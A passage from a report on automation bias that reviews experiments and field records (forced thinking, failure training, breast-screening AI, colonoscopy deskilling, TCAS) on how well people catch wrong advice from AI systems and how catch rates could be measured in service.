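The benefit could be smaller in a hospital. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. When errors arise naturally, language models trained on similar material may share them, and the traffic light could then be green for a wrong diagnosis.

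A confidence display may also lead users to check only the doubtful cases. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, some participants said they accepted any answer above a confidence cutoff, usually between 80% and 100%. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and marks 50 as doubtful, including six of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 50 saves much time but can catch at most six of the ten errors.

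Bansal and colleagues tried to discourage blind acceptance by explaining both the AI's answer and the alternative whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They had more reason to doubt the AI but still had to find the right answer themselves.

A system can go further and give no advice in doubtful cases, replacing some misleading output with an announced loss of function. This helps only if the user can manage without the advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), a study of financial advice, predicts that withholding advice will not reduce the mental burden on users with little expertise. They still have to make the decision and also work out why the system gave no answer. A hospital that used an advisory system to support less experienced staff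 would face this problem in the hardest cases.

### Making users think before they see the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared advice that appeared immediately with three designs meant to make users think before accepting it. In these designs, participants answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to request it. The 199 online participants had to identify the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures.

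| Result | No AI | Immediate advice | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forced thinking reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people with no AI. About a quarter of them rejected the wrong suggestion and then chose another wrong ingredient. Participants rated the forced-thinking designs as significantly more complex and slightly lower for trust and preference, although the differences in trust and preference could be due to chance. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a manufacturer that relied on user ratings might choose the design with more over-reliance.

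Overall accuracy hardly changed because participants also used correct suggestions less. The averages imply that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. On those figures, forced thinking would lower overall accuracy if fewer than about one in five suggestions were wrong. This is a rough estimate, but a certified adviser should be wrong far less often than that. Forced thinking would then be worthwhile mainly where following wrong advice is much more dangerous than rejecting good advice.

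Waiting also takes time. A controller who received 60 suggestions an hour and waited 30 seconds for each would spend half the hour waiting, unless they did other work in the meantime.

Later evidence on how well these designs work is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists forced thinking among the methods with positive effects. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three versions of forced thinking failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent, particularly among participants who do not enjoy demanding mental work. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that people give language models, notes that some researchers have found that forced thinking worsens automation bias.

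Professionals who commit to an answer first can still abandon it, as physicians in the dermatology study did in about a third of the cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so committing first may still have helped somewhat. Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 70 clinicians that included a more elaborate version of this approach, in which the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. *AI Consilium* reports that diagnosis improved in this trial, but a catch rate cannot be derived from that improvement.

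### Warnings and practice with failures

An operator can hear about a system's failures or experience them in training. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment on warnings with 144 students. It used the same kind of flight simulation as the 1999 experiment by Skitka's group. The computer failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives, which accurate instruments contradicted.

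One group of students learned that they could check the computer's directives, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the three groups followed 64%, 55% and 43% of the wrong directives, respectively. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, which had no effect.

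None of these instructions reduced omission errors, possibly because a wrong directive gives users something to check, while nothing prompts them to look for an event the system missed. The AI Act's duty to make users aware of automation bias most closely resembles the third group's training. That training raised the catch rate for wrong directives from 36% to 57%, which is still far below what would be needed for a severity rating.

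Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experiencing failures works better. They used the same kind of simulated life-support system as Manzey's later experiments, with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded. All the students were told that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter made sure they knew it had. In the test, the aid missed two faults and then gave one wrong diagnosis.

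| Error in the test | Only heard about failures | Also experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| First fault without an alarm | 80% missed it | 18% missed it |
| Second fault without an alarm | 22% missed it | 18% missed it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters accepted it | About three-quarters accepted it |

Practice with missed faults greatly improved students' response to the first missed fault in the test. Students who had only heard about failures nearly caught up by the second, after experiencing one in the test. The practice did not improve students' response to the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues report the reverse in an earlier experiment. Students who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they did not monitor the system any better when no alarm was sounding.

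Trainers would therefore need to include every important type of failure. This is harder for a learned model than for a simple alarm, because the model's developers may not know all the ways it can fail. For example, if an airline shows pilots only an adviser that misses aircraft, they could be unprepared for one that reports an aircraft in the wrong place.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is consistent with these experiments, in which the best training reduced errors without eliminating them. Training also did not fully protect the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that started training earlier, giving second-year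 medical students a lecture on AI's limitations and practice on cases using a chatbot.

### A second person and accountability

The experiment in Skitka's report also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than the students working alone.

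Across the experiment, participants followed an average of 54% of the wrong directives. If two people each followed 54% independently, and either could stop the error, the pair would follow about 29%. A difference that large should have been easy to detect with 48 pairs. However, the students had no training in working as a crew, whereas airline pilots practise speaking up and cross-checking. Skitka cites a related simulator study in which pilots working in pairs also showed automation bias, but that study had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

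The result fits the Process Safety Leadership Group's warning that people may take less care when someone else is checking. A second person would probably help more if they reached a conclusion from different information before seeing the advice. The three language models in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did something similar by assessing the cases separately from ChatGPT.

Making one person answerable for the outcome might counteract shared responsibility. Mosier and colleagues tried this with airline pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect. Only in a later analysis did they find that pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so telling pilots that they will be held responsible may not make them check more.

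*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging experiment, in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when the researchers held them accountable. The result may not apply to an adviser that is wrong once in 1,000 uses, because accountable users would have far fewer errors to find.

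### Planted errors in daily work

Airport security equipment can insert an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener responds, the machine reveals that the weapon was not in the bag. This gives screeners regular practice at finding something they rarely see, and lets their managers measure how often they find it. Screeners search the X-rays themselves, so their results do not measure how well people check a machine's advice.

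A hospital or control room could plant wrong recommendations in the same way. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, planting ten more errors would increase the number the user encounters from one to 11. The experiments in which participants experienced failures suggest that this would make people check more carefully, although those experiments were short and used students. Planted errors could also make users reject more good advice.

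Planting errors throughout service would also avoid the inflated catch rates of simulator trials, because the company would measure people under the conditions they work in. The measured rates would still be misleading if planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

The company must be able to withdraw a planted error before it does harm. Software could do this before a radiologist signs a report, but not safely when a pilot has five seconds to respond to a collision advisory. Even in radiology, the safety assessment would have to include a new failure condition, that the software fails to withdraw the error.

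None of the experiments above took place in live operation, so the last column of the table gives the closest test or use of each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Effect on catching wrong advice | Main cost | Closest to real operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Helped when checking was much easier than the task; made errors harder to catch in some other tasks | Reading time, and more trust in wrong advice | Physicians answering written questions with citations |
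| Displayed confidence | Raised scores by 7.6 points across right and wrong advice; no separate catch rate | Less attention to errors made with high confidence | Physicians judging written cases |
| Withheld advice | No measured catch rate; removes some wrong advice | User must manage alone in hard cases | A study of financial advice |
| Forced thinking | Right answers to wrong advice rose from 8% to 27% in one study; no benefit in another | Time, complexity and some lost good advice | Clinicians in a randomised trial |
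| Warnings and instructions | Detailed training raised the catch rate from 36% to 57%; a "Verify" prompt had no effect | Training time | Students in a flight simulation |
| Practice with failures | Cut misses of the first silent failure from 80% to 18%; no effect on wrong diagnoses | Simulator time for each type of failure | Engineering students in a plant simulation |
| Second person | No measurable improvement | Another member of staff | Pilots in a simulator, without a solo comparison |
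| Accountability | No significant effect on pilots | Possible blame for errors that are hard to detect | Airline pilots in a simulator |
| Planted errors | Not measured for advice | Interruptions, and harm if a planted error is not withdrawn | Airport screeners searching X-ray images |

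## Records and surveys of advisory systems in service

Records from hospitals, cockpits and ships show how people use advice over months or years, under real workloads and with naturally occurring errors. But few routine records show whether the advice was right. Organisations also tend to change other things when they install a new system, and users often choose when to use it, so a simple comparison of results with and without the system can mislead.

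### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether to investigate them. The FDA approved it in 1998 after promising tests on selected sets of images. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying more for its use in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

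Results in routine use were disappointing. At seven American facilities that adopted the software between 1998 and 2002, the share of healthy women who received a normal result fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The facilities found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adopting it and 4.20 after.

Those facilities used an early version of the software on film, and their radiologists were still learning to use it. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, addressed both problems with records of 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists. The radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with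 the software did not change these results.

Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without the software. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Differences in skill between radiologists cannot explain this gap, because each was compared with themselves, but many worked at several sites, whose patients may have differed. The researchers advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis. The radiologists may have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. In an earlier reader study, radiologists were less likely to report some kinds of visible cancer when the software had not marked them.

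Radiologists also had good reason to ignore the marks. For every 1,000 women, even on the most optimistic estimate of its benefit, the software would reveal one extra cancer and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist could therefore rely too much on the software when it marked nothing and too little when it marked a real cancer.

### Newer AI in breast screening

Newer systems based on machine learning have done better. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and 98.5%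 of healthy women in each group received a normal result.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that missed them and the next one due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, enough to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the earlier records. But the trial compared two complete screening processes, so these results do not show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

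*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites in Germany. The AI system tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only if a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious and the system had classified it as highly suspicious. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalling slightly fewer women for further tests.

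Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because most of the women concerned had no further tests. This will become partly clear from their interval cancers and next screening results.

The "normal" tags provide rare evidence about omission errors in service. The AI assessed every mammogram, but only radiologists who used its viewer were supposed to be guided by the result. The published counts therefore make it possible to compare how many cancers radiologists found with and without the viewer among mammograms the AI had tagged as normal.

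| Mammograms tagged normal by the AI | Read with the AI viewer | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus meeting | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Led to a biopsy | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 mammograms | 13 | 23 |

If missed cancers were equally common in both groups, the radiologists using the AI viewer would probably have found about 36 cancers, not 20. They may have looked less carefully at mammograms tagged as normal, which they read in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for untagged ones. Even so, missing 16 cancers would be a small loss compared with the 204 found through the safety net.

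However, the difference is only borderline statistically significant, and the radiologists' choices could have produced it. They could see the tag in their worklist before they chose a viewer. Some read the mammograms tagged normal in the AI viewer and then switched to other software, which had better tools for suspicious cases. If they also switched when a tagged mammogram looked suspicious, cancers would have moved into the group without AI. The adjustment for this self-selection also had a large effect on the main result. Before it, the two groups' detection rates differed only slightly, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000.

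### Advice that users reject

Users reject much of the advice they get, but a high override rate does not prove that they rely on it too little. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), an AI system in Scotland checked 10,889 mammograms alongside the usual two readings, and the readers did not see its results. The system flagged 1,345 that the readers did not recall, and these went to an extra review. Reviewers rejected 96% of these flags, often because the area had not changed since an earlier mammogram or looked benign. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer.

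Most of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds. This could mean that reviewers dismissed flags carelessly or that most flags were obviously false. The three-year follow-up that could help distinguish these explanations is not yet available.

Old mammograms can provide the answer sooner because the women's later diagnoses are already known. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used images from 50,000 women screened in London. Where the first reader and the AI disagreed, or where a centre's rules required another look, pairs of readers made the final decision. They overruled the AI in 93 cancer cases where it had correctly recommended a recall. Of these cancers, 28 had originally been found between screenings and 52 at the next screening, three years later.

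This was a reader study, not a record of live use, but it shows why rejected advice is hard to score. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. In those 36 cases, the reader was right to dismiss the AI's mark, even though the recommendation to recall the woman was correct. In a log that recorded only "recall" or "no recall", this would look like a failure to follow good advice.

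Prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations, has the longest record of overrides. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues examined about 157,000 alerts in American outpatient care in 2014. Doctors overrode just over half, and reviewers who checked a sample of patients' records judged about half of those overrides appropriate. The other overrides suggest that doctors under-use the alerts, probably encouraged by the many they are right to ignore. These override rates don't measure how often doctors followed a wrong alert.

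### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Long use of an adviser may also change how well people work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark possible growths on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then switched it on or off according to the date, so the researchers could examine colonoscopies done without AI by doctors who used it on other days.

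The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

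The main objection is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by making doctors tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might instead have changed their habits. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible cause.

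Results on the days with AI support partly support this objection. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant. A heavier workload or a change in patients would lower detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it.

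The fall was also larger at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the fall may have been mostly in detections of less dangerous growths.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table compares their work without AI to the Polish results.

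| Doctors | Measure | Before AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | Patients with an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | Patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | Patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant after adjustment. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss of vigilance that lasted only while the AI was in use could explain both results. The Norwegian study also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline that mostly affected them. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports no decline in detection without AI at a Japanese centre over three years, but the doctors may have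 been improving for other reasons during that time.

Replying to letters about their study, the Polish researchers called it hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. In one of those letters, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the examination. They proposed regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

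The question matters for severity ratings because an announced loss of an advisory function often counts as minor. This assumes that users will do about as well as they did before they had it. If the Polish result were entirely due to AI, losing the system would leave patients about a fifth less likely to have an adenoma found than before the hospital bought it.

None of this means patients are worse off while the AI is working. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reported that detection rose with AI, whatever the doctor's skill, in more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. The researchers compared 42 randomly selected hospitals that had received the equipment with 97 that had not, so the result does not depend on which hospitals were keenest to adopt it.

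### Collision advisories and electronic charts

Pilots' responses to TCAS are easier to record than doctors' responses to a diagnosis, because radar and flight recorders capture both the advisory and the manoeuvre. In 2007, MIT Lincoln Laboratory published preliminary results from the Boston area, where only 13% of pilots' responses were as prompt and strong as TCAS was designed for. Another 63% were in the right direction but too slow or too gentle, and 24% were in the opposite direction.

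Some of the pilots who moved the wrong way had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they didn't need to follow the advisory, though radar cannot confirm this. The results show that people may not follow advice reliably even when they are trained to obey it, which is a problem for a safety assessment that assumes a response within five seconds. The results don't show how often pilots catch wrong advice, since TCAS may have been right in every case.

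Ships keep fewer useful records of how officers use electronic charts, so Danish and British accident investigators went to sea to watch and interview the officers. Their joint study, published in 2021, found that officers valued the continuous display of the ship's position but often got little help from the automatic warnings, which many found distracting. The study suggests that the crew of the *Ovit*, who had relied on their display in much the same way, were not unusual, although officers may behave more carefully with an investigator on the bridge.

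### What users report about themselves

Questionnaires are much cheaper than observation. In 1993 Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman published the complacency-potential rating scale, which asks people how much they agree with statements about everyday automation, such as cash machines. It measures an attitude that might lead to complacency, not whether someone skips a check. Trust questionnaires usually ask about a particular system, but they also measure attitudes rather than behaviour. The life-support experiments by Manzey's group showed that stated trust is a poor guide to whether people check.

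In the London mammography study, readers were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases where they wrongly overruled it, compared with 48% of all AI cases that went to a final decision. Their opinion of the advice matched what they did with it but did not indicate whether it was correct. A manufacturer that collected only satisfaction scores would have concluded that the AI performed worst in cases where it had correctly recommended a recall.

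Surveys of people who have not used a system are even less direct evidence of behaviour. In an EASA survey on the ethics of AI, 231 aviation professionals rated their acceptance of hypothetical uses, and the average answer was slightly above the middle of a seven-point scale. The survey helps EASA understand what worries people in the industry, but it cannot show how they would treat an advisory system after a year of correct advice. People with strong views may also have been more likely to respond.

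Confidential reporting schemes, such as the one NASA runs for American aviation, collect accounts of real mistakes from people who might otherwise keep quiet about them. These reports can reveal failures that no designer thought of. But they leave out wrong advice that a pilot followed without ever learning it was wrong. They also cannot be used to calculate how often the advice is wrong, because nobody counts the flights on which the same advice was right or the crew corrected it without filing a report.

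Self-report is most useful for explaining what a log contains. The German researchers learned from feedback sessions, not from the data, that radiologists were switching viewers, so they had to change their planned analysis. Otherwise, they might have published a badly biased comparison.

### What a log would need to contain

To measure a catch rate in service, an organisation has to record the advice, what the operator did with it, and what later turned out to be true. The studies above show how each of these records can go wrong.

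| Record | What it should include | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The exact output, the software version, and every case where the system gave none | Nobody can tell what the operator saw |
| Operator's action | The judgment before the advice, if there was one, and the final decision | Agreement may be independent or may be over-reliance |
| Later truth | A finding that does not depend on the advice or the operator's decision | Accepted errors count as correct advice |

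Gaps in the advice record can be large. In the Scottish study, a software fault kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and the system excluded another 1,260 mammograms as unsuitable. Together, these cases accounted for more than a third of the eligible women. Advice can also change during a study. The manufacturer of the German system updated its AI models three times, so a single catch rate for the whole period might not be accurate for any version.

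The correct diagnosis or reading is usually the hardest information to obtain. If a doctor copies an AI's mistaken diagnosis into the patient's file, a hospital that compares the two will miss the error. The correct result has to come from a source the AI did not influence, such as a biopsy, a later screening or an independent sensor.

Organisations also tend to investigate cases where someone suspected a problem, which are the wrong cases for this purpose. Doctors, for example, seldom learn whether reassuring advice was correct when everyone accepted it, because no one ordered further tests. In the German study, radiologists caught 20 cancers that the AI had tagged as normal. If follow-up revealed another 20 in the same group, the radiologists would have caught 50% of the cancers the AI missed, but only 10% if it revealed another 180.

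A random audit of accepted advice can fill this gap without waiting for harm. Suppose operators receive 10,000 recommendations, accept 9,700 and reject 300. Experts check all the rejected ones and find that 60 were wrong. They then check a random tenth of the accepted ones and find four wrong, which implies about 40 in all. The operators therefore caught 60 of roughly 100 errors, a catch rate of about 60%. But with only four errors in the sample, the true rate could be between about 37% and 85%.

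More accurate systems are harder to audit because their errors are rarer. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, 10,000 recommendations will contain about ten errors, and an audit of a tenth of the accepted ones will probably find one or none. To collect the 299 errors needed to demonstrate a 99% catch rate, an organisation would have to log about 299,000 recommendations and check whether nearly all of them were correct. That may be possible for a national screening programme or a large airline if instruments can do the checking automatically, but not for a single control room whose system makes a few recommendations a day.
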